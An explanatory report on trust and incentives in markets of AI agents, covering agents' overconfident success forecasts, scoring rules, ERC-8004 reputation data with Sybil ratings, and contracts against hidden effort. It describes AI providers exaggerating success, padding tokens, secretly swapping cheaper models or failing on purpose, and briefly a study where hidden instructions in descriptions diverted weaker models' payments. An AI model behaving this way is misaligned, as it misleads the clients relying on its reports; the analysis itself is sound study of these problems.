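Suppose that the errors are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve, and that half of the forecasts are too short. The average distance from the centre of a bell curve is 0.798 standard deviations, so a typical factor F implies a standard deviation of σ = ln F / 0.798. The 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so the multiplier is e^(1.645σ). For a typical factor of 2.9, σ is about 1.33 and the multiplier is about 9. An agent that forecasts one hour for the table could promise it only for 21:30, half an hour after the order ends.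 With a typical factor of 1.5, the multiplier would be 2.3 and the agent could promise the table before 15:00.

Forecasts in AgentTime tended to be too long. Astra's were typically off by a factor of 2.9, but they were also 1.4 times too long on average, which would lower its multiplier to about 6. The same calculation gives about 5 for Fable and 2.4 for Sol. Sol's forecasts miss by the most, but it needs the smallest multiplier because they already contain a good deal of slack. Correcting the bias doesn't remove the scatter, so all three agents would still have to quote roughly seven to eight times the typical runtime for a given forecast. These figures come from very varied tasks, and a provider that makes one kind of table should do much better.

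### Predicting whether the work will pass

Providers whose runtime forecasts include spare time are unlikely to find a similar margin in their forecasts of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changing several files in an existing project. For each task, one agent wrote the solution and a separate agent using the same model estimated its chance of success. The estimating agent could read the project but not run any code.

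| Model | Predicted before the work | Predicted after the work | Predicted after looking for bugs | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

Seeing the finished work did not noticeably improve the estimates. Estimates made afterward were higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure 51–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made beforehand did slightly better, at 53–64%, though the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from how difficult the task is.

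Telling reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working, but the fix failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount. The provider could get the same reduction more cheaply by adjusting ordinary estimates to match past results, since looking for bugs roughly doubled the cost of a review.

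Newer models have replaced all three, but more recent measurements show the same tendency. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks. The open model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 and 15 points, and two small models were overconfident by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so the same stated probability from different providers can correspond to very different success rates. Overconfidence can also persist well into a job. According to *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average but succeeded 31% of the time.

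*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly large gap. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. After the researchers removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average prediction for these was 61.7%, but it resolved 9 (10.3%). Open research problems are far harder to judge than a product table. Including only problems with high estimates also exaggerates the gap, because such a list will contain many overestimates. A provider that bids only on jobs it expects to complete selects in the same way.

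Agents can also underrate their work. In another preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Opus 5 usually rated its finished programs more than 10 points below their test scores, while Sol consistently rated its own too high.

Even inflated probabilities can help a provider decide which jobs to take. Khaitan and colleagues' model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, but only 5 of the other 70. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that stated confidence was useful for ranking tasks but needed recalibration before it could be read as a probability. A provider can recalibrate with the same kind of log it uses for runtimes. If its agent stated about 90% for 50 earlier tables and 30 of them passed, the provider should quote 60% the next time the agent states 90%.

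### Rewarding an honest probability

A provider that knows its work has a 60% chance of passing may still claim 90% to win the order. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. The best-known one is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated probability, y is 1 if the work passes and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25, and Khaitan and colleagues' model did worse, scoring 0.351.

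Suppose the client pays a forecasting fee of $10 × (1 − (q − y)²), where q is the provider's reported probability that the table will pass, and y is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The provider believes that the table has a 60% chance of passing. If it reports 60%, it earns $8.40 when the table passes and $6.40 when it fails, or $7.60 on average. If it reports 90%, it earns $9.90 or $1.90, or $6.70 on average. For a true probability p, the expected fee is $10 × (1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²), which is highest when q equals p.

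A rule that looks just as reasonable can reward exaggeration. If the fee were $10 × (1 − |q − y|), an agent with a 60% chance of success would earn an average of $5.20 by reporting 60% and $6.00 by claiming 100%.

A similar rule applies to deadlines. Suppose a provider loses 1 point for each hour its quote exceeds the actual runtime, and 19 points for each hour the runtime exceeds its quote. Its best quote is then the 95th percentile of its runtime forecast, where the 95% chance of losing 1 point for quoting an hour too long balances the 5% chance of losing 19 for quoting an hour too short.

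A scoring rule only works if the forecast has no other consequences for the provider. In the example, exaggeration costs 90 cents in expected fees, while the order earns the provider a $30 profit. Exaggerating is therefore profitable if a claim of 90% makes the provider even slightly more likely to win the order. A larger fee would discourage this, but it could tempt the provider to forecast 0% and then fail deliberately, which would earn the full fee. The rule can't make a provider well informed, but it does reward better information. A provider that can tell beforehand which tables will pass would earn close to $10 per forecast.

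The same formula can be used to train an agent. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The agent made six attempts at each task and stated at every step how likely the attempt was to succeed. After each attempt, the training rewarded each probability according to its Brier score against the final outcome, with small additional terms. Earlier methods rewarded confidence in a single answer or in the current step, which may be correct even when the whole job fails.

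Across four versions of the training, the agent's average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, much closer to the roughly 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. An agent could achieve most of that improvement by learning how rarely it succeeds, so Hathidara also checked whether high confidence had become a better sign of success. Among the tenth of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent still completed about 20% of its attempts, so its forecasts improved but its performance on the tasks did not.

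The agent mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. In ALFWorld it got no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, though in a second text game it improved somewhat at this in the first few steps. Recognising risky tasks is more useful to a provider deciding whether to accept an order, but warning a client that a job has gone wrong requires telling good attempts from bad ones. Hathidara ran these live tests mainly on the 7-billion-parameter model, with a smaller check on one twice that size, so the gain for larger models is unclear. A client can't see how a provider trained its agent, so it has to judge the provider's forecasts by comparing earlier ones with what the provider delivered.

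## Choosing a provider by its record

A client can use a provider's record of past deliveries to judge whether the provider is good, and can threaten to take future orders elsewhere if the record gets worse. The threat can't improve the work of a provider that lacks the ability, but the next client can still learn from that provider's history of failed tables. The threat matters more for the extraction agent, which can do careful work but earns $12 more if it doesn't.

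### When future orders keep a provider honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argue that a seller will keep a promise that no court enforces only if it earns more than its costs on each sale and expects to lose those earnings once buyers discover that it cheated.

Suppose that the extraction agent makes a profit of π on each careful job and gains an extra g from a careless one. The main provider catches a careless job with probability q, and then never hires the agent again. Otherwise, each job leads to another with probability δ. The agent's expected profit from future jobs is

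V = πδ + πδ² + πδ³ + … = πδ/(1 − δ).

Carelessness brings in g now and costs V with probability q, so honesty pays when qV ≥ g.

In the example, π and g are both $12. If q is 0.25, V must be at least $48, which is the profit on four more jobs. The expected number of further jobs is δ/(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 0.8. If the main provider caught every careless job, a δ of 0.5 would be enough. If it caught only one in ten, δ would have to be about 0.91.

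This calculation assumes that the extraction agent keeps its $30 even when the main provider catches it. If the main provider could withhold the payment, a smaller chance of further work would be enough. The agent must also be unsure which job is its last, because V is zero on a job it knows is its last. Since software often discards an agent after a single task, future orders have to matter to the agent's owner.

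Price competition can remove the incentive to take care. If several careful extraction agents underbid each other, the price will fall towards their cost of $18, leaving them little profit to lose. With δ at 0.9 and q at 0.25, an agent needs a profit of at least $5.33 per job for care to be worthwhile, so the price must be at least $23.33. A client that always takes the lowest bid may therefore get careless work from agents that are able to take care. In Klein and Leffler's account, sellers compete away part of this extra profit by spending on brand names and other assets that lose their value if the seller cheats.

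A public record strengthens the threat because other clients can also act on it. The main provider alone might have only a 50% chance of needing the extraction agent again, which is too low for the threat to work. If other clients read the record and avoid the agent after a failure, δ is the chance of another job from any client.

### How many jobs it takes to know

A short record is weak evidence that a provider is reliable. If a provider's true success rate is p, the probability that it completes n independent jobs without a failure is pⁿ. For p = 95%, this probability first falls below 5% at n = 59. A client therefore needs to see 59 successes in a row before it can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the provider's success rate is at least 95%. For a rate of 99%, it needs 299. If one job fails, the client needs a record of 93 jobs instead of 59 to support the 95% rate. Twenty successes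 in a row support a rate of only about 86%. A provider that makes one table a day needs about two months to establish a 95% rate and ten months to establish 99%.

The record also includes only the failures that somebody noticed. Suppose the extraction agent is careless on 20% of its jobs, its careful jobs always pass, and the client catches a quarter of the careless ones. Its recorded success rate will still be 95%. A record can therefore show how often work passed the check, but it is only as informative about quality as the check is.

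Clients have to choose long before they have 59 observations, so they need a way to compare short records. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, score a provider with r successes and s failures as

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

This score is the average of a beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is after r successes and s failures, assuming all rates were equally likely at first. A provider with no record scores 50%, and one with a single success scores 67% instead of 100%. Nine successes in ten jobs give 83%, while 90 in 100 give 89%, because luck is less likely to explain the longer record.

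Jøsang and Ismail also let old results fade by multiplying both counts by a factor below 1 before adding each new result. If a provider succeeds 100 times and then fails five times in a row, its score without fading is still 94%. With a factor of 0.9, the five failures lower its score from 92% to 58%, a much better warning that something has changed. However, a score that reacts quickly can't also measure a high success rate precisely. A factor of 0.9 limits the record to the equivalent of about ten jobs, far too few to distinguish a 95% success rate from a 90% one.

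This matters more for AI agents than for most human suppliers because an owner can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The agent keeps its name and its record of 100 successes, but a different system now does the work. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) notes that even independently verified scores can become outdated when the model is updated or fine-tuned, and that a score for writing code is not evidence of skill at creative writing. The client could count only the jobs done with the current model, if it can find out which model that is. But a provider that makes one table a day and changes its model every month would never reach 59 jobs on the same version.

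An old record may still be useful after such a change because it shows how the owner behaved, including whether they tested new models before using them on paid work. That is a reason to keep a long record for the owner and a separate, shorter one for each version of the agent.

### Starting again under a new name

The threat of losing orders doesn't deter a provider that can escape its record. Suppose the main provider catches the extraction agent being careless, and the agent's owner registers a new agent the same afternoon and finds just as much work. The owner has lost nothing, so carelessness is profitable no matter how likely further orders are.

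Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem with a model in which players meet a series of strangers and can change their names for free. Cooperation can survive only if established players treat newcomers badly until the newcomers have built up a record, because otherwise a cheater could start again under a new name. Honest newcomers suffer the same treatment, but Friedman and Resnick show that no other arrangement does much better while names remain free.

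The cost of starting again, E, replaces V in the earlier condition. If the extraction agent is sure to return after the main provider catches it, honesty pays when qE ≥ g. With q at 0.25 and g at $12, E has to be at least $48. A newcomer could pay this by charging only its $18 cost, instead of $30, for each of four jobs. But an agent that has just begun these jobs has little to lose by starting over, so they protect the client less than a $48 fee paid in advance. A bond costs honest newcomers less, because they get it back.

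Friedman and Resnick's other solution is a name that each person can obtain only once. A trusted issuer checks each applicant's identity but doesn't have to reveal it to the other players. For AI agents, the issuer would have to check the owner's identity, since one owner can create any number of agents.

There is good evidence that human buyers pay new sellers less. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006), an established dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards under his usual name and under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his usual name. In a smaller experiment, one or two negative ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay a fairly new seller.

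The same percentage of the extraction agent's $30 would be about $2.40 per job. A newcomer would have to accept that discount for about 20 jobs before it added up to $48. So the eBay premium, though real, may be too small to deter cheating when checks miss most careless work. The estimate also comes from one dealer in cheap collectibles, and software buyers may weigh records differently.

### A public record for agents

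ERC-8004 is an attempt to give AI agents a shared record that no single company controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it as an extension of the A2A protocol, and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. It consists of three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token, which points to a file describing the agent's services and how to reach them.
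- The Reputation Registry stores ratings. A client submits a number, up to two labels for what the number measures, and optionally a link to further evidence. It can later revoke a rating but not delete it.
- The Validation Registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof or a statement from secure hardware.

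An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required an agent that accepted a task to sign a permission before the client could rate it, and limited ratings to between 0 and 100. The permission requirement would have kept strangers from posting ratings, but an agent's owner could still have given permission to their own accounts. The deployed version accepts almost any number as a rating and lets any account rate an agent, except the agent's owner and authorised operators.

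Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch until 13 May 2026. The Validation Registry was not yet running on any of them. They found that most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents never had a description file. Nearly 50,000 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, shared a single description of a trading agent.

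| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
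| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The second row counts services that agents list. Xiong and colleagues did not hire the agents to test those services, so the share that could deliver a table is probably even lower.

Sybil identities are accounts that one party controls while posing as many separate users. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first funds, directly or through other accounts, from the same source. This method could wrongly flag unrelated customers of one exchange, and it misses anyone who funds each account from a separate source, so the percentages are estimates. Still, the behaviour of some groups leaves little doubt that one party controlled them. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts were never active again.

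False ratings are also cheap. It would take 59 successes in a row to support a 95% success rate. An agent doing one job a day would need two months to earn them, but its owner could fake them on Base for about 16 cents.

### What would make the ratings trustworthy

According to Xiong and colleagues, a score must meet four conditions before a client can rely on it. They found that ERC-8004's ratings met none of the four, and proposed a fix for each.

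| Condition | Finding | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings measure the same thing on the same scale | Scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollar revenues all share one field | Fix a unit and range for each label, and define one standard label for an overall rating |
| A few ratings can't swing the result | One rating can move an agent's average to any value | Use a median or trimmed average, and limit each reviewer's influence |
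| Each rating reflects a real transaction | 95–100% of ratings include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | Require a settled payment or a confirmed task |
| Faking a score costs more than it can earn | On Base, a rating costs $0.0027, while the median paid agent has received $0.70 | Make reviewers stake money that they lose after a successful dispute, or weight ratings by payments |

The second problem is that the ratings being averaged have practically no limit. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of (n + 1)τ − nm will move the average to τ. If our table provider has 20 ratings averaging 95, a competitor can pull the average down to 50 by posting a single rating of −850. Limiting the range would prevent extreme ratings, and using a median would make a single rating nearly harmless, but neither would stop a competitor with 80 accounts.

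Requiring proof of payment would also do less to prevent false ratings than it seems. On Base, 770 ratings already came with such a proof, and 92.6% of them were from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. ERC-8004 doesn't check these proofs, so a reviewer can enter anything. Even a genuine payment proves little if an owner can pay itself, and fictitious payments already make up a substantial share of the traffic on Base. A false rating would then cost only the transaction and platform fees, since the rest of the money comes back. Weighting ratings by the amount paid has the same weakness unless the fees are high enough to deter false ratings.

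A stake seems the most promising of the proposed repairs because it could make each false rating expensive. But it works only if somebody can decide whether a rating is false, and honest clients might stop leaving ratings if they had to risk money each time. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest a milder first step, which is for the registry to report how many of an agent's ratings have evidence behind them.

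ERC-8004 is meant to make ratings public in a common format, while others decide which reviewers to believe and how to calculate a score. It was never meant to settle whom to trust by a raw average. The earlier draft from Ethereum concedes that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and the deployed version requires anyone requesting a summary to say which reviewers to include.

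This division of labour is reasonable, and it means the study's findings apply to the data available in May rather than to everything that could be built with it. But Xiong and colleagues reply that the expected systems for rating reviewers have not yet emerged. Selecting by label doesn't make ratings comparable either, because reviewers use the same label on different scales. The service Helixa ignores the raw average and calculates its own score, but this helps only the clients that use Helixa. A client that hires a provider it doesn't know through the registry today has to find trustworthy reviewers itself.

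An agent choosing a provider is also unlikely to find many reviews by other agents. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis of the registry's early activity, found that most ratings came from ordinary accounts and that registered agents rarely interacted with each other.

An owner can sell an agent's token, and the ratings go with it. In the forum discussion *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that buyers would be trading rated agents with no guarantee of the same results. A resale market might encourage an owner who plans to leave the business to keep the agent's record clean. It could also let a careless owner buy a good record and attract customers with it until poor work ruins it.

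### Trusting what providers claim

Without a usable record, a client may fall back on what providers say about themselves. These claims are unreliable even when honest, because agents tend to overestimate their chance of success. If providers lie, carefully comparing their claims can lead to a worse choice than picking at random.

Prakash showed this with a simulation of ten providers whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, while three exaggerated by 0.35 to 0.45, enough to put their claims above all the others. A client that always chose the highest claim hired an exaggerator every time and got an average quality of 0.55. A client that chose at random hired one only a quarter of the time and averaged 0.68.

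This result depends on how many providers exaggerate and by how much. Prakash varied the share of providers that exaggerated, the size of their exaggerations and the number of providers. Choosing by claims was worse than choosing at random in 10 of the 36 combinations, mostly where at least 30% of providers exaggerated by a medium or large amount. When fewer providers exaggerated, or the exaggerations were smaller, choosing by claims could still be better than choosing at random.

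Clients in the simulation did far better when they could rely on verified scores, getting an average quality of 0.95. But these scores were the providers' true quality, so the result shows the benefit of perfect information rather than what a real testing service could achieve. Prakash also tried the idea on ten reasoning tasks. The three providers were Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences, which claimed the highest quality. Choosing by claimed quality scored 8.90 out of ten, while choosing at random and choosing by verified score both scored 9.30. Ten tasks are too few to establish a difference of 0.4, and Sonnet judged the answers, including its own.

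Prakash proposes labeling each quality score with its source. The provider may have claimed it, the client's own software may have measured it on earlier jobs, or a third party or an outside benchmark may have confirmed it. Clients could then ignore the provider's claims or give them less weight. Scores from the client's own jobs are the hardest to fake, but a client that rarely buys tables won't have many.

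Providers can also include false evidence in their descriptions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft, where customers' agents ordered from agents acting for restaurants or building contractors. Some businesses advertised invented awards, certificates or customer reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored these, but GPT-4o and two small open models sent more money to businesses that made such claims. Hidden instructions in a description often diverted all of the weaker models' payments to the business that wrote them. Today's models are more capable than any of these, but a client should still get ratings from a source the provider can't edit.

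### Taking the first offer

A good record matters little if clients don't compare providers before choosing one. In the same experiments, Bansal and colleagues found that customer agents accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the most balanced result, in the contractor market, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

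The customers' total benefit fell as the number of search results rose from three to 100. It dropped by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

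This habit weakens both uses of a record. The client passes over better providers that take longer to reply, and providers have more reason to reply quickly than to do good work. If the extraction agent's chance of another job depends on how quickly it bids, it loses little when a client catches it being careless. The experiments can't show how strong this effect would be, because their agents had no memory of earlier orders and no ratings from them. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may favor fast replies less.

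A simple remedy is probably to withhold offers from the agent until bidding closes. When the same study varied only the position of three identical businesses in a list of search results, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Their problem seems to be acting before all the offers arrive, rather than comparing offers once they have them. The Contract Net of 1980 already had a closing time for bids. The client that needs the product table could accept bids until 12:10. Its software could then show the agent all the bids together, each with the provider's record on similar tables, in an order that doesn't depend on when they arrived.

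## Setting pay when effort cannot be seen

An extraction agent that expects no further orders will take care only if its pay for the current job makes care worthwhile. The main provider, which is the client in this deal, must tie that pay to something it can observe, such as whether the records pass a check. Economists study hidden effort with the principal-agent model, in which the client is the principal and the provider, here the extraction agent, is the agent.

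### Two conditions for careful work

The pay must make the provider prefer accepting the job to refusing it and, once it has accepted, prefer careful work to careless work. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) is a classic treatment of this problem.

Suppose the main provider pays w if the records pass its check and l if they fail. Careful records always pass, and the check catches careless ones with probability q. Care costs the extraction agent $18 and carelessness costs $6, so the two conditions are

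w − 18 ≥ 0 (it accepts), and

w − 18 ≥ (1 − q)w + ql − 6 (it takes care).

The second condition simplifies to q(w − l) ≥ 12, so only the difference between the two payments matters. A flat fee makes this difference zero, so no flat fee, however high, can induce careful work. If the check catches a quarter of careless jobs, the difference has to be at least $48.

If the main provider could collect money from an agent that fails the check, it could pay $18 for a pass and charge $30 for a failure. The agent would then break even whether or not it took care, and a few cents more for a pass would make careful work the better choice. The main provider would pay about as much for careful work as it would if it could see the agent's effort.

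Often the agent can't lose more than its fee, a restriction economists call limited liability. The lowest l is then zero, so w has to be $48. The extraction agent profits $30 on a careful job, and the main provider keeps $12 of its $100 instead of $30. The extra cost of motivating an agent whose actions are hidden is called the agency cost. Limited liability is realistic for short-lived software agents, unless the owner puts up a bond.

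The lowest fee that works is $18 or $12/q, whichever is larger, where q is the share of careless jobs the main provider catches. The present fee of $30 is therefore enough if the main provider catches at least 40% of careless jobs and withholds the fee after a failure. If it catches two thirds, a fee of $18 is enough, and limited liability adds nothing to its costs.

A check that sometimes fails careful work makes care much more expensive. If careful records pass 90% of the time and careless ones 75%, the fee for a pass has to be $80, so a careful job earns $72 on average. The main provider would lose $12 on the whole order.

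Better information can replace higher pay. Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, restates Holmström's informativeness principle, which holds that an additional signal lowers the agency cost if it adds new information about what the agent did. Suppose the main provider also gets request logs from the source sites, which independently expose a quarter of careless jobs. The two checks together catch 44%, and the necessary fee falls from $48 to $27.43. Running the first check twice would not lower the fee if it gave the same answer both times.

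### What an AI provider can hide

An AI provider's hidden effort is mostly its choice of model and the amount of computation it uses. Earlier research found it hard to detect a substituted model from its answers alone, according to *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026). The stronger remedies require the provider to release statistical data or to run the model on hardware that can prove what it ran.

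Payment per token, the usual way to charge for language models, makes the problem worse. Suppose the extraction agent charges $10 per million tokens. It pays $6 per million to run a strong model and $2 per million to run a cheap one, and a careful job takes three million tokens on the strong model.

| How the agent does the job | Fee | Computing cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 3 million tokens | $30 | $18 | $12 |
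| Strong model, padded to 4.5 million | $45 | $27 | $18 |
| Cheap model, 3 million tokens | $30 | $6 | $24 |
| Cheap model, padded to 4.5 million | $45 | $9 | $36 |

The fee doesn't depend on whether the records are right. The agent earns more by padding its reasoning and still more by switching models. It could also overstate the token count, which the client can't see either.

A fixed price removes the reward for padding, but it rewards the agent for stopping too early and still lets it keep the savings from using a cheaper model. Like payment per token, it does not reward accuracy. The provider also has to pay for overruns, which is a reasonable argument for payment per token when nobody can forecast the length of a job.

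### Paying a share of the value

Another option is to give the provider a share of what the work is worth. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, work out how large that share should be when the provider privately chooses both a model and a number of tokens. They measure quality q as accuracy in percent, and treat each point of accuracy as worth one unit of money to the client. A model that spends x tokens reaches

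q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach and k is how fast it gets there. Each additional token helps less than the one before.

The client pays a share α of the value, and each token costs the provider c. The provider therefore chooses x to maximise αq(x) − cx. The first token adds αMk to its pay, so it does no work at all unless α is above

τ = c/(Mk),

which Sreenivas and Larson call the activation threshold. Above the threshold, the provider stops when the next token would cost more than it earns, at x = ln(α/τ)/k. Substituting this into the curve gives a quality of M(1 − τ/α).

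The client keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α). A higher share α buys better work but leaves the client a smaller fraction of the work's value. The derivative with respect to α is M(τ/α² − 1), which is zero at α = √τ, so the best share for the client to offer is the square root of the threshold τ.

If the threshold is 0.04 and the quality ceiling is 90, the best share is 0.2 and the quality is 90 × (1 − 0.04/0.2) = 72.

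| Share paid | Quality | Client keeps | Provider's profit after computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 54 | 48.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 72 | 57.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.4 | 81 | 48.6 | 24.1 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 0 | 74.8 |

The two parties together would gain most at a share of 1, where the provider bears the full cost of each token and receives its full value. Their combined gain would be 74.8 units, up from 66.2 at a share of 0.2. The client could agree to this if the provider paid it up to 74.8 in advance for the right to do the job. Under limited liability the provider can't make that payment, so the client settles for lower quality. Sreenivas and Larson show that adding a fixed fee to the share wouldn't help, since it would cost the client money without changing the provider's choices.

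The assumption that each point of accuracy has the same value suits a batch of customer questions, where every right answer is useful by itself. It suits the product table less well, because a table with 72% of its prices right would be nearly useless to a shop and would fail the acceptance test.

### When the provider can switch models

The square-root rule assumes that the provider has only one model. Suppose it can also use a cheaper one with a ceiling of 60 and a threshold of 0.01. At a share of 0.2, the cheaper model is more profitable, so quality falls from 72 to 57 and the client keeps 45.6 instead of 57.6.

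The provider switches to the strong model at a share of about 0.26, where both models earn it the same profit. At 0.25 it uses the cheap model and delivers a quality of 57.6, while at 0.26 it delivers 76.2. The client should pay just enough to cause the switch. It then keeps 56.4, compared with 48.6 at a share of 0.1, the best share for the cheap model. A client that adjusts the share in small steps could easily miss this jump, because just below 0.26 each increase reduces the amount it keeps.

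Some pairs of models have no switching point. If the stronger model also has the lower activation threshold, the provider never uses the weaker one. If the stronger model's extra accuracy is worth less than its extra cost, no share up to 1 will get the provider to use it, and using it would bring the two parties no combined gain.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted the quality curve to small open models, using 2,962 medium-difficulty competition problems from MATH and 12,032 multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects from MMLU-Pro. The curve fitted closely once they allowed for a "burn-in", the tokens a model uses before it gets any answer right. On MATH the burn-in ranged from 134 tokens for the smallest Llama model to 1,009 for a DeepSeek reasoning model. The provider has to recover the cost of these tokens too, so it needs a larger share before it will take the job.

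A simple learning program then played the provider. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a random share, chose a model and a token budget, and saw its profit on 16 questions. It did not have the fitted curves, but it learned to switch models close to where the theory predicted.

| Pair of models | MATH: predicted switch | MATH: learned switch | MMLU-Pro: predicted switch | MMLU-Pro: learned switch |
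|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B and 7B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The program also behaved as predicted when no share that a client would pay could make it switch models. On MATH, a 1.5B DeepSeek model can reach 75% accuracy and the smallest Llama model only 50%, but DeepSeek had a long burn-in and cost 1.5 times as much per token. The program was predicted to switch to DeepSeek only at a share of 1.33, and it always chose Llama.

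A second program played the client and tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds. For the Llama pair on MATH, it settled close to the predicted best share. Based on the fitted figures, that share is about 0.37, which is also the switching point. It would be 0.23 if the provider had only the larger model.

These results show that the theory is consistent and that both sides can find its answer by trial and error. They are weaker evidence of what a client should pay, because Sreenivas and Larson chose the token prices, usually so that a switch would occur. They also gave the provider's program a formula with the same mathematical terms as the theory, though a version without this help showed similar trends after more rounds. The client's program faced a provider that had stopped learning, and two parties that keep adjusting to each other might not settle at the same point.

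### Paying for results when checking costs money

Proposals to pay for the quality of generated text predate today's agent markets. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) considered companies that bought text by the token and couldn't tell which model had written it. They proposed contracts that pay according to an evaluation of the text and work even if the client doesn't know the provider's exact costs. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, notes that these contracts correspond to statistical hypothesis tests. In effect, the client tests which model did the work and pays for results that the better model is much more likely to produce.

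In the extraction job, checking a larger sample sharply reduces what the main provider must pay for careful work. Suppose the strong model gets 98% of prices right and the cheap one 90%, and the main provider pays only if every price in the sample is correct. With a sample of one, it must pay $150 for a pass to make the $12 of extra effort worthwhile. With a sample of ten, the strong model passes 82% of the time and the cheap one 35%, so $25.62 is enough. The average payment for careful work falls from $147 to about $21.

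Larger samples cost more to check, however. If the client always pays a fixed cost for each check, that cost doesn't change the best share in Sreenivas and Larson's model. It only determines whether the client should offer the job at all. In the example with a single model and a share of 0.2, checking would have to cost less than the 57.6 units the client keeps.

The client can save money by running a cheap check first and a closer one only if the first result warrants it. Under the adaptive contracts that Saig and colleagues studied in 2026, the client announces beforehand which first results will lead to a closer check and what it will pay in each case. The provider then chooses a model. Finding the best such contract is computationally intractable in general, but feasible if there are few models or if the two checks are independent.

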